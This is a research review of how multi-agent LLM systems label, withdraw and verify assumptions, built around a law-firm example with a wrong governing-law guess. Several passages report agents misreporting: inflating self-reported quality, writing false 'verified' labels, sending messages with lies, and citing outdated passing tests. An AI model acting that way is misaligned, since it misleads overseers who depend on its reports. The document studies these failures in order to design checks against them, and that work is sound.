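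Source labels can have just as little effect on actions. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave open models 450 tasks, each in two versions that differed only in whether a statement came from a trusted source. The change altered the chosen action in 5.4% of cases where the statement was competing evidence and 1.7% where it was supporting evidence. This is not always a fault, since an agent may have had other good reasons for the same action. But a designer can't expect changing a label to change what the agent does.

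Agents also often rely on false reports from other agents. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions about long documents using a subagent's reading report. When the report contained a false claim, the models used it in their final answers 94.7% of the time on average. The figure was 40.1% when the task was only to summarise documents, and 68.0% for false web search results. In web searches, a "Low" reliability label reduced the use of false results in every model tested but did not eliminate it. Instructing models to verify what a tool returned worked best overall.

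The opposite danger is that an agent believes a false label. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described its source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's changed little. Following a source with a 90% record may be reasonable, but it means that labeling an unchecked governing law "verified" could do more harm than leaving it unlabeled, at least with a model like Gemma.

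False "verified" labels can arise without any intent to deceive. Cao and Dou's agents had to write "verified" summaries of claims that nobody had verified, and a similar instruction in an office could put the same false label in its files. Agents that grade their own work add another risk. Raja cites a 2026 finding by Prakash that choosing agents by their self-reported quality can be worse than choosing at random if the agents can inflate those reports.

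Even a true statement about a source may not help a model judge how reliable the source is. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) told GPT-5-Mini that it had searched the web and verified that a named source gave a certain answer. The correlation between the source's reliability and how far the model changed its answer was 0.01 with this assurance and 0.02 without it. "Verified" is also too vague for a label, because it could mean that someone confirmed either the quotation or the fact.

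Both dangers are smaller if software controls the status and acts on it. The firm could let agents write "assumed", "reported" or "inferred", but accept "checked" only with a link to the clause and a log entry showing that the agent opened the contract. A program could then hold any letter about a time limit until the governing law is marked "checked", whether or not the drafting agent notices the label. This rule would also delay letters whose assumed law was right, but only for as long as it takes to open the contract and read one clause.

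## Expiry and withdrawal of assumptions

Suppose somebody at the firm opens the supply contract and finds the clause choosing Scots law. They can quickly correct the label on "English law", but the time limit, the draft letter and the memory entry still reflect the old answer. The firm needs *withdrawal*, which removes a statement and any conclusions that have no other support. It also needs *expiry*, the point after which nobody may use a statement without checking it again, because some statements stop being true without anyone noticing.

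### Never true, or no longer true

The assumption "English law governs the supply contract" was never true, while "the claim is in time" can be true today and become false next spring. If an assumption became false on a known date, the work that relied on it before then was sound, so the firm only has to review later work that relied on it. If it was never true, the firm has to review everything that relied on it.

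The two cases also need different records. If the parties to the maintenance contract replaced English law with Scots law in March, the firm should keep the old entry and give it an end date, because someone may ask which law governed in January. The guess about the supply contract was never true. The firm may want to keep it to explain its own letter, but only if it is marked as an error.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a memory system for agents. Tether's instructions allow the model that updates the memory to downgrade a stored verdict when new evidence shows that it no longer stands, but to delete a record only if it was made in error.

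### Three kinds of expiry

| A statement expires | Example | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed time | "The claim is in time", until April 2027 | The date has passed | An amendment the day after the last check |
| At an event | "English law governs the maintenance contract", until any amendment | The contract has changed | A change that nobody reports |
| At the end of a task | "Assume English law", until the fee estimate is done | Someone reuses the assumption for a deadline | A wrong premise within the task |

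A fixed expiry time suits a conclusion whose end date an agent can calculate. If the breach happened in early April 2021, the six-year limitation period under English law ends in early April 2027. No document changes on that day, so a system that waits for new documents will miss it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens in a benchmark of facts that an assistant derives from a fictional person's records. Depending on the test, 4% to 12% of the changes in the right answers happened only because time had passed, as when a task became overdue.

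For other statements, a fixed time is a rough substitute for knowing when something changed. Suppose a contract has a small chance $\lambda$ of amendment each year and the firm rereads it every $T$ years. At a random moment, the stored clause is out of date with a probability of about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

If 4% of contracts change each year and the firm rereads them annually, about 2% of its entries are out of date at any time, provided they were all correct initially. But a guess with a 25% chance of being wrong is as likely to be wrong on the first day as on the last, so an early expiry date helps only by making someone check the contract sooner.

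Expiry at an event is more precise if the firm watches for the right event. One memory system in *MemShift* rechecked a fact whenever anything new arrived in the source it came from, such as the calendar. Because every source kept receiving entries, it rechecked over 99% of the facts that had not changed. A narrower version monitored only the groups of records the model had cited. It detected every change in a definition but missed new records that should have counted towards an answer. A firm that watches only the signed contract could similarly miss a side letter that amends it.

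If assumptions expired at the end of each task, the fee estimate's assumption would not have reached the deadline calculation, but the client would still not have been protected from the intake agent's guess, because the guess, the research and the letter all belong to one task.

### Recording the reasons for each conclusion

Withdrawal is an old problem in computer science, called *truth maintenance*. In *A Truth Maintenance System*, Doyle (1979) observed that programs have to make assumptions in order to act, and have to revise their beliefs when new information contradicts those assumptions. His system therefore records the reasons for each belief. His earlier paper, *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977), explains that a program can use such records to trace a belief back to its assumptions and, when it retracts an assumption, to update the affected beliefs without starting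 again.

A list of the premises on which a conclusion rests is a *dependency record*. The "rests on" column in the firm's provenance labels is a simple one. With a letter for each statement and the default spelled out, it becomes:

| Statement | Reasons |
|---|---|
| $E$: English law governs the supply contract | Default, unless the file shows another law |
| $B$: the breach occurred in April 2021 | The client's email |
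| $L$: the time limit is six years | $E$ and the Limitation Act |
| $T$: the claim is in time | $L$ and $B$ |

De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, explains that systems of Doyle's type give each statement the status "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). They also allow reasons of the form "unless there is evidence to the contrary, infer A". The default for $E$ works this way. When someone records the Scottish clause, $E$ goes out. $L$ and $T$ also go out, because each has lost a reason it needs. The breach date stays in because it doesn't depend on English law.

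"Out" means that a statement is not currently believed, and de Kleer warns against confusing this with belief in its negation. After the withdrawal, the file contains no conclusion about whether the claim is in time. "The claim is out of time" would be a new conclusion and would need its own reasons: Scots law, the five-year limit, the breach date and the absence of anything that interrupted the period.

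This matters if the file also contains the supplier's letter from two years ago ($A$), which acknowledged the debt and so restarted the five-year period under Scots law ($S$). $A$ and $S$ then give $T$ a second sufficient set of reasons, so $T$ still holds when the file shows that Scots law governs instead of English law.

De Kleer's own system makes such cases easy to handle. It labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which the statement follows. Treating the breach date and the letter as assumptions too, the label for $T$ is

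$$label(T) = \{\{E, B\},\; \{S, B, A\}\}.$$

If $X$ is the set of assumptions that the firm currently accepts, $T$ has support when at least one set in its label lies entirely within $X$:

| Assumptions accepted | Is there support for "the claim is in time"? |
|---|---|
| $E$, $B$ | Yes |
| $B$ | No |
| $S$, $B$ | No |
| $S$, $B$, $A$ | Yes |

A program builds the labels from the recorded reasons. "Six years" has the label $\{\{E\}\}$ and the breach date has $\{\{B\}\}$, so a conclusion that needs both receives the set $\{E, B\}$. Lecture slides from TU Wien's *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* list four requirements for a label. Each set must be free of contradiction and sufficient to derive the statement, the label must cover every way of deriving it, and no set may include an unnecessary assumption. With $n$ assumptions there are $2^n$ possible sets, so labels can become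 long, though rarely for a file with one contract.

The labels also let a system hold contradictory assumptions at the same time. If the orchestrator combines a letter drafted under English law with a deadline calculated under Scots law, the combined file depends on both assumptions, $\{E, S\}$. Once the system records that the two laws cannot both set this time limit, the combined file loses its support. The letter and the deadline each remain available under their own assumption until somebody reads the contract to find out which law applies.

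Keeping withdrawn work also lets the system reuse it. If the contract turns out to be an early draft and the final version chooses English law, the system can restore "six years" and "in time" without repeating the research. De Kleer gives the example of a small search problem in which trying every combination took 24 demanding calculations and ordinary backtracking took 14, eight of them unnecessary. Dependency records avoid nearly all of those eight.

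### Truth maintenance among several agents

In a multi-agent system, one agent may hold a premise and another the conclusion that depends on it. Here the intake agent supplied "English law", and the research agent holds the conclusion based on it. Singh's lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018) describe a distributed system in which a statement can have one of three statuses. It is "in" if the agent has a valid reason of its own, "out" if nobody should believe it, and "external" if the agent relies on another agent that must hold it "in". When an agent adds or removes a reason, the system works out which statements are affected and relabels the shared ones. The research agent's "English law" would be "external", so it would become "out" as soon as the intake agent withdrew the assumption.

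Singh also lists a requirement that beliefs not be circular, which the firm's memory could easily violate. The entry "client: English law" came from the finished file, and the next intake summary may cite that entry. If an agent then refreshes the entry from the new file, the entry and the summary appear to support each other, and both would remain after the original guess was withdrawn. A system has to trace the reasons back to something outside the circle, such as a document.

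*Multiagent truth maintenance* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1991) gives an algorithm that maintains consistency within each agent's beliefs and across the data that agents share. The algorithm finds a consistent state if one exists and otherwise reports failure. Malheiro, Jennings and Oliveira (1994) required less agreement, allowing agents to take different positions on the same fact if each position has an appropriate justification.

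This work solved the problem of keeping conclusions in line with their reasons when the reasons are spread over several agents, but not the problem of wrong reasons. If all three agents at the firm accept that English law applies, their beliefs are consistent even if it does not. The early systems also received each reason in an exact form from the program that drew the inference, whereas language model agents mostly receive prose.

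### Recognising that a memory no longer holds

STALE, a benchmark published by Chao and colleagues in 2026, tests whether agents recognise memories that have become invalid. Its second type of case is closest to the firm's problem, because the new information changes a premise without mentioning the memory that depends on it. For instance, a traveller changes destination, and nobody says that the earlier train recommendation no longer applies. Three tests in each case check whether the agent identifies the current state, rejects a question that assumes the old state, and adapts its behaviour to the new state when no one points out the change.

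The third test is hard even when a system has already retrieved the right text, and better search would not fix failures of this kind. According to Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, Chao and colleagues found that a memory system called LightMem failed the test in 78.6% of the cases in which it had already retrieved the updated evidence.

Xiong and colleagues built TRACE for an agent that rejoins a team after others have changed the shared work. TRACE compares the agent's memories from when it left with a record of what has happened since. It first removes memories explicitly marked as outdated, such as those with an expired validity period or a link to a replacement. A broad scan then looks for events that might have undermined a premise of the remaining memories, and a separate verifier decides whether each event invalidates the memory for the current task. The surviving memories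 must also pass checks on permission, dates, relevance and source. If they cannot cover the agent's open duties, TRACE resets or blocks the return.

To test it, Xiong and colleagues turned STALE's second type of case into episodes in which one agent leaves, four teammates change the shared state, and the agent comes back. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent passed all three tests.

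| Model | Best of five simpler methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 18.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.6 | 42.9 |

The choice of model made a larger difference than TRACE did, and two of the three models still failed most episodes with TRACE. Much of the gain came from the inference step. Removing it lowered Qwen's average accuracy on the three tests from 52.3% to 26.5%. On another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced the old, TRACE had no consistent advantage.

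Inferring dependencies at the last moment also uses many tokens. In a smaller comparison with Qwen, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per episode, 2.3 times as many as the simpler methods, and reached 58.9% accuracy. CUPMem, which works out the current state whenever new information arrives, used almost 2 million tokens and reached 80.6%. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% after short absences to 43.3% after long ones, since there were more events to compare with each memory.

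### PACMI: following the links

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that starts with a graph already showing which memories depend on which. The system resembles older truth maintenance systems, but has four states instead of two. An *active* memory can support current work. A memory that *needs verification* depends on something that changed. A *historical-only* memory is mainly for questions about the past, and a *superseded* one states a value that newer evidence has replaced.

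When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with the stored memories and identifies those the evidence directly replaces, which become "superseded". A program then follows the outgoing links, one step at a time. A memory that the old value supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used such a memory becomes "historical-only". If several paths reach the same memory, it receives the state furthest from "active". The system keeps all the original text, but when it searches for current information, it adds 0.12 to the score of an active memory and subtracts 0.22 from that of a superseded one.

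In the supply contract example, the Scottish clause would supersede "English law governs", the six-year limit would need verification, and the letter would become historical. But "superseded" implies that English law once governed the contract, which it never did, so someone who asked which law applied last month might get the wrong answer. PACMI's code has further states for contradicted and invalidated memories, but its benchmark does not test them.

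The benchmark contains 100 cases with six memories each, and 300 questions that ask about the present, ask about the past or rely on an outdated premise. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, which linked related notes without tracking their validity. Nearly all the difference came from questions with an outdated premise, such as one asking for restaurants near a home the user has moved out of.

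The dependency links contributed little to this result. When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched off the step that follows the links, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.057$). Removing a separate check for outdated premises raised errors on questions with such premises from 3 to 50 out of 100. There were so few memories that the new evidence reached the model in 98.7% of cases, and the model could often work out the consequences itself. With thousands of memories, it would have to rely more on the links, but this experiment did not test that.

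### Tether: withdrawing conclusions when an agent reads them

Tether received a more demanding test. Its agents published objects such as software libraries, which depend on other objects, and a library might rest on a model signed with a certain key. If $own(v)$ means that version $v$ has no fault of its own, the rule is

$$pass(v) = own(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u \in parents(v)} pass(u).$$

When somebody revokes the key, the revocation notice names only the key. The agent's memory "the library passed verification" was true when the agent stored it, but it doesn't refer to the notice.

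Tether stores a list of the exact versions on which each verdict depends. The model writes this list when it records the verdict, because the relevant documents are usually in its context then. When an agent consults the memory, a program follows the links through the whole store and withdraws every passing verdict with a premise that has failed or has a newer version on record. The agent then sees the withdrawn verdict as unsettled, not as failed, and can check the object again.

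The main test involved 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object. The table's middle column covers only objects that should not have been published because something they depended on had failed.

| Memory | Wrongly published | Checks per object, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
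| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, the engine behind Zep | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, all earlier verdicts withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked most objects instead of relying on its memory. In a smaller test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the agent had to trust its memory, and it published 37% of the affected objects with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

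The results for separate facts show why searching the memory is not enough. When the search returned nothing about the failed premise, the agent published 645 of the 657 affected objects that it decided on without a check. When the search did return a record about the premise, the agent still published 199 of 318, so having both facts in its context did not reliably lead it to connect them.

The rate of wrong publications also depended on when Tether withdrew a verdict. Writing the withdrawal permanently into the store raised the rate from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the model that later updated the memory treated these entries as things someone had reported. Recalculating withdrawals at each read avoided this and took less than 0.1 milliseconds per request.

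The firm could link "the claim is in time" to version 1 of the supply contract, so that an amended version would trigger a withdrawal. But Tether would not have caught the intake agent's guess of "English law". Its verdicts came from a verification tool, and a withdrawal starts only when something on record fails or changes, which the guess would not do until somebody read the contract.

### Finding dependencies in ordinary prose

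Dependency links are easy to follow once they exist, but identifying them is harder. PACMI's benchmark supplies them as annotations, and Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that extracting them from raw text is an unsolved problem. TRACE has models infer the links when an agent returns. Tether has a model record them in advance, which works well under favourable conditions. When the user stated a dependency in the same message that asked for the verification, the model recorded 2,574 of 2,578 links.

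The results were worse when the dependency and the verdict arrived in separate sessions:

| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Affected objects wrongly published |
|---|---|---|
| With the request for verification | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

In these tests, the agent wrongly published 1 of 370 affected objects when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

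Long chains are more fragile. If each link is missing with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a chain of $d$ links has a gap is

$$1-(1-p)^d.$$

The firm's chain has two links, from English law to the six-year limit and from there to "in time". If each link independently has a 10% chance of being missing, there is a 19% chance that the conclusion will remain in place after the assumption of English law is withdrawn.

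These tests were still easier than office work, because every dependency was stated in an explicit sentence, such as "Service heron v2 is signed with key kestrel v1", and the model never had to infer one. The client's letter says "you have six months left to sue" without naming the premise behind it. Models also differ in how reliably they keep the records. When a user mentioned a failure in passing, gpt-6-luna, the main model in the tests, did not record it in 1.7% of cases, compared with 22% for Qwen3.5-35B.

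In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a model to turn each remark in a conversation into operations such as "observe", "support" or "revise", and a program to track which statements depend on which others. They prove that withdrawing a premise affects exactly those conclusions linked to it by a recorded chain of dependencies. The proof does not cover dependencies that the model failed to record.

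Asking the drafting agent to list its premises would help, but the agent would omit English law if it had not noticed that it was assuming it. For common types of conclusion, the firm can specify the required premises itself. For example, a form for time limits could require the governing law, the date of the breach and any acknowledgment of the debt, each with a link to its source. An empty field would show what was missing before anyone had to withdraw anything.

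### Removing too much or too little

A missing link leaves a wrong conclusion in use, while a false link only causes an unnecessary check. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured both effects by altering Tether's records. Deleting 20% of the links raised the rate of wrong publications of affected objects from 0.3% to 21.2%. Adding 20% more false links left safety unchanged but doubled the checks on unaffected objects, from 0.15 to 0.30 per object.

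This favours withdrawing doubtful assumptions, as long as the agents have time to check again. When Wang, Wu and colleagues allowed only one check for every two objects, an agent without memory held back 44% of the objects fit to publish, whereas an agent with Tether held back 1 of 279. A law firm that withdrew every governing law it had stored after finding one mistake might miss a real deadline while its agents reread contracts.

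Tether sometimes withdraws too much. In the main test it withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct, always because something they rested on had a newer version. It also keeps only one list of premises for each verdict and withdraws the verdict if any premise fails. PACMI similarly downgrades any memory it can reach from the old value. Neither would account for a second sufficient set of reasons for "the claim is in time", as de Kleer's labels would. The system of He and colleagues comes closer because it stores separate assertions of the same claim as separate records, each with its own support.

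Deleting old text can also remove too much. One method in PACMI's tests had a model rewrite outdated memories in place. This method answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past. If the client later complains, the firm will need to know what its file contained on the day it sent the letter.

After a withdrawal, the system has to replace the lost conclusion, and this step can fail too. In one *MemShift* test, the user changed a definition, such as who counts as an important contact. A memory that never detected the change gave the right answer for 7.5% of the affected items. A memory that detected nearly every change and used a small model to recalculate the answers got 6.7% right, because the model was poor at the calculation. When a program did the calculation instead, at least 91% were right.

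If the firm withdraws the assumption of English law and runs the intake agent again on the same email, it will probably get the same answer. The agent needs the contract for the second run. Once somebody has established the law and the relevant dates, a program can add the five or six years more reliably than a model can.

### When an agent has already acted

PACMI, TRACE and Tether control what an agent relies on next, but their tests do not cover how to repair the effects of actions already taken. *MemShift* describes another system, MemoRepair, that withdraws everything derived from a bad source and then recalculates, rewrites or removes it. This requires a complete record of which items were derived from which sources. MemoRepair also applies only to stored material, so it cannot recall a letter the firm has already sent to a client.

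The firm can still find what it has to correct if its dependency records include actions as well as statements. An entry such as "letter sent to the client on 6 October; rests on 'the claim is in time'" lets a program trace the mistake about English law to the person who received the advice. The firm can simply change an internal calendar entry, but it has to tell the client about the error in the letter, and a lawyer should decide how.

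The urgency of a correction depends on what the recipient can still do. In the original example, the Scottish period ended six months ago, so a correction can't save the claim, although it may stop the company from paying for a hopeless lawsuit. If the breach had happened four and a half years ago, a correction next week would protect the whole claim, but one in a year would be too late. The firm should therefore contact people who may be relying on a false deadline before it cleans up its own memory.

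It should also notify any agents still working on the case. An agent that received the intake summary yesterday has "English law" in its context, and changing the shared memory does not change that text. The simplest remedy is to stop those agents and restart them with a corrected file. If an agent has to continue, it needs an explicit message that English law was an error and that the six-year limit and the advice based on it no longer apply. The agents in STALE often failed to infer such consequences on their own.

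## How assumptions are verified, and when

*Verification* means testing a statement against something that could show it to be false. Labels can mark "English law" as unchecked, and dependency records can show what to withdraw if it is wrong, but finding out that Scots law governs the supply contract takes verification.

Let $E$ stand for English law and $N$ for any other law. A check can tell them apart only if at least one of its possible results $r$ is more likely under one than under the other:

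$$P(r \mid E) \neq P(r \mid N).$$

Reading the contract tests an assumption about which law governs it, because an agent that reads a clause choosing Scottish law will rarely report English law. A check that gives the same results whichever law governs doesn't change the odds that the assumption is right, however carefully an agent carries it out.

### Five checks on one assumption

| Check | What the agent compares | Can it discover that Scots law applies? |
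|---|---|---|
| Ask the client | "English law" with what the client knows | Yes, if the client looks at the contract or remembers the clause correctly |
| Read the contract | "English law" with the signed clause | Yes |
| Repeat the calculation | The deadline with the six-year limit and the date of the breach | No |
| Give a second agent the original documents without the first conclusion | Its own reading with the first agent's | Only if the documents include the contract |
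| Let a second agent review the summary | Parts of the summary with one another | No |

Repeating the calculation can catch a wrong month, but it can't show whether English law governs, because six years minus five and a half is six months either way. A reviewer of the summary might usefully ask where "English law" came from, but wouldn't find the answer in the summary.

The fourth check depends on what is in the bundle. If the bundle contains only the client's email, the second agent can't copy the first agent's guess and may notice that the email doesn't name a law. But it may also make the same guess by default.

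Agents seldom make the useful checks unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and held documents the others couldn't see. It reports no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Agents checked such claims only when the protocol forced them to. In one antitrust case, an agent reported that an expert report and a sales file had not been provided, but other agents had both and it had never contacted them.

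Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging, so they may have missed a few checks. Their agents also had no shared files, whereas a firm can give all its agents access to the contract.

### How later stages hide a bad premise

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how hard an error is to find as it passes through a pipeline. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text.

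Singh and Pawar used 140 questions and planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, for example by changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. They then applied two detectors to the text from every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Text from | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
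|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into derived ones. The client's case shows why this step matters. An agent can compare "English law governs" directly with a clause, but "you have six months left to sue" could follow from different premises:

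- English law and a breach five and a half years ago: 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 years.
- Scots law and a breach four and a half years ago: 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 years.

A reviewer who sees only the conclusion can't work out which premises produced it. A conclusion written in prose can leave even less to check. If a letter just advises a company to "start proceedings soon", it states neither the law nor a figure, so a reviewer looking for inconsistencies will find none.

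The measured fall from 72.0% to 50.9% may partly reflect errors that disappeared from the text, which would be less worrying than errors becoming harder to see. In a later experiment with another model, about 39% of the planted errors could no longer be matched in the final report, although nobody had checked anything. The writer may have left some of those figures out.

Reasoning alone also missed errors at the first stage, where five models found between 51.4% and 87.0% of them. The models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, which often looked plausible. "English law" is also plausible for a British company, so a stronger model reading the same summary would have little basis for flagging it.

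### One check at the end, or one at each handoff

In a further experiment, Singh and Pawar compared pipelines with no checks, one check at the end, and a check at each of the three handoffs. Every check used a program that compared numbers with reference values.

| Result | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
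| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But no agent remained to correct the report after their end check, so that check could only detect errors. The checks at the handoffs passed corrections on. The 42-point difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A fairer test would have sent the final report back for correction.

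The checks at the first, second and third handoffs flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. These percentages understate how well the later checks work, because each is a share of all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. The writer's text still contained 24.6% of the errors. If every error the last check flagged was among these, that check found about 43% of them.

Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escaped each check to predict how many errors would pass all three:

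$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%.$$

Together, the three checks flagged 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone. The other 23.1% passed all three. The checks used the same method and reference values, so they tended to miss the same errors.

The checks added only about 0.9 seconds per report, and just one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But in 87 of the 266, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without using the right one, which left a gap and lowered the quality score. The firm should therefore give the research agent the Scottish clause, not just a note that "English law" is wrong.

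Such speed was possible because the program already had the right figures. The law firm has no equivalent until it obtains the contract.

Singh and Pawar also recommend checking each statement before it enters persistent memory. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the evidence for a statement before agents store it or pass it on.

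### When a correction arrives late

Agents may keep working during a check, so the correction may apply to an earlier version of the file. In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) models this delay by treating each agent's belief as a number and its error as the distance from the truth. In each round, an agent moves towards its neighbours' beliefs, while a verifier pushes it back in proportion to the agent's error $\delta$ rounds earlier.

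If influence between agents runs equally in both directions, the network's error splits into separate patterns. Apart from any constant pull by faulty agents, each pattern follows

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t - \beta x_{t-\delta}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the size of the error, $\beta$ is the strength of the correction, and $a$ is the share of the error that would remain after a round of discussion alone. Suppose $a = 1$, the delay is two rounds and the error has been 1 for some time. With $\beta = 0.8$, the error becomes 0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and −1.56 over the next four rounds, then swings back beyond +2, because the verifier keeps correcting an error that has already gone. With $\beta = 0.3$, the error overshoots slightly and then dies out.

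As $a$ approaches 1, the correction has to stay below

$$\beta_c = 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}$$

for the error to die out. This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five, so slower verification calls for gentler correction.

Itkin also considers where to place a limited number of correctors, which are agents with access to evidence. For a set $R$ of agents with correctors, the method tries to minimise

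$$H(R) = \operatorname{tr}\,(G + \kappa I + W_R)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $G$ represents the links between agents, $\kappa$ is the correction that all agents receive, and $W_R$ adds an extra pull towards the truth for each agent in $R$. In a simplified system without delays, random disturbances cause less error when $H$ is lower. The method adds one corrector at a time, always where it lowers $H$ most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

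In an example with 15 agents in three linked groups, eight correctors placed this way lowered $H$ from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement lowered it almost as much, to 2.5, and choosing the agents with the most links lowered it to 2.9. Itkin gives another example in which the placement with the lower $H$ has a larger average squared error under constant faults. He has not tested the method with language models.

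The model's assumptions fit the law firm poorly:

- **Links:** Influence must run both ways, but the firm's agents form a one-way chain.
- **Verifier:** The correction always points towards the truth, but a real verifier may be wrong.
- **Beliefs:** A numerical estimate can overshoot the truth, but a choice between English and Scots law can't do so in the same way. Agents might still switch back and forth.

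The experiments don't settle whether real checks behave like this. In one, a program calculated corrections from the known answers to eight numerical questions and gave them to agents instructed to follow both the corrections and their peers' estimates. Delaying the corrections by five rounds raised the variability of Qwen3.6-35B's error from 0.055 to 0.265, and five of the six models tested showed a clear increase. But the program imposed the correction rule, so the experiment mainly shows that agents can pass on a delayed signal.

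Itkin then ran a test on 400 factual questions with a language model as the verifier, and compared immediate feedback with feedback delayed by five rounds. The agents declined to answer so often that the results can't show whether delay made their errors more or less variable. The share of right answers was 1.5 percentage points higher with the delay on one dataset and 1.0 point higher on the other, but both differences could be due to chance.

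The June version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) claimed that experiments confirmed the predicted oscillations and that factual checking eliminated them, but the September revision makes neither claim.

If a check is delayed, the firm's letter may go out before the check is finished. The firm can pause work that depends on a premise while somebody checks that premise. It should also link the result of each check to the version that the verifier examined, so that no agent applies a comment on the first draft to the third.

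### What signatures and tool records can prove

If the intake agent reports that it has read the contract, the research agent has only its word. In Ghosh's *PCM* (2026), short for Proof-Carrying Messages, a message carries evidence for its claims. The agent makes its tool calls through a *signer*, a separate program it can't control. The signer adds a record of each call to a log that the agent can't write to. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, with a mathematical proof that they are in the log, and the receiver gives each claim one of three results. Applied to the law firm, they would look like this:

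| Result | When the receiver gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | Records written by someone other than the agent establish exactly what it claims | "I opened the supply contract", with a record from the document system |
| Unproven | The evidence is missing, shows less than the claim, or is only the agent's own report | The same claim, with only the agent's report |
| Failed | The claim is malformed or the evidence contradicts it | "A partner approved this letter", with a record of the partner refusing |

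An unproven claim may be true, and the receiver can still treat it as testimony. The claim "English law governs" would be unproven at best, because it rests only on the intake agent's word.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. The protocol rejected 626 of these and accepted 76 with the false claim marked unproven. It wrongly accepted the other 10, in which the sender cited software tests that had passed before the code changed but failed afterward. A receiver using plain Agent2Agent, a common standard for messages between agents, accepted all 712 lies.

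Plain Agent2Agent doesn't try to check claims, which makes that comparison less impressive. Most of the lies also concern things that a signer can record or a receiver can check mechanically, so the 1.4% error rate doesn't predict how many false statements about law or contracts a firm would accept.

For the supply contract, the boundary would run roughly as follows:

| Claim | Can a signature or tool record prove it? |
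|---|---|
| The intake agent sent this message | Yes |
| The agent opened a particular file on 5 October | Yes, if the document system made the record |
| The file contains the quoted clause | Yes, if the record identifies the exact file and a program compares the words |
| The file is the final contract | No, unless someone reliable has recorded which version the parties signed |
| Nobody has amended the contract since | No, because the sender chooses which records to attach |
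| The clause covers this dispute | No, because somebody has to interpret it |

All the positive answers also depend on an honest signer. An agent that could control the signer or write to its log could produce convincing records of things that never happened.

### Missing checks and faulty checks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of 14 types of failure in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. MAST is based on more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that these frameworks had failure rates of 41% to 87%.

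Verification problems account for 23.5% of the failures: 6.2% for stopping too early, 8.2% for missing or incomplete checks, and 9.1% for checks that approved wrong work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents this breakdown as a result from its own runs, but futureagi, in *why do multi agent llm systems fail*, attributes the same figures to MAST. According to Meiklejohn, none of the three most common types of failure involves verification. The most common was repeating steps, at 15.7%.

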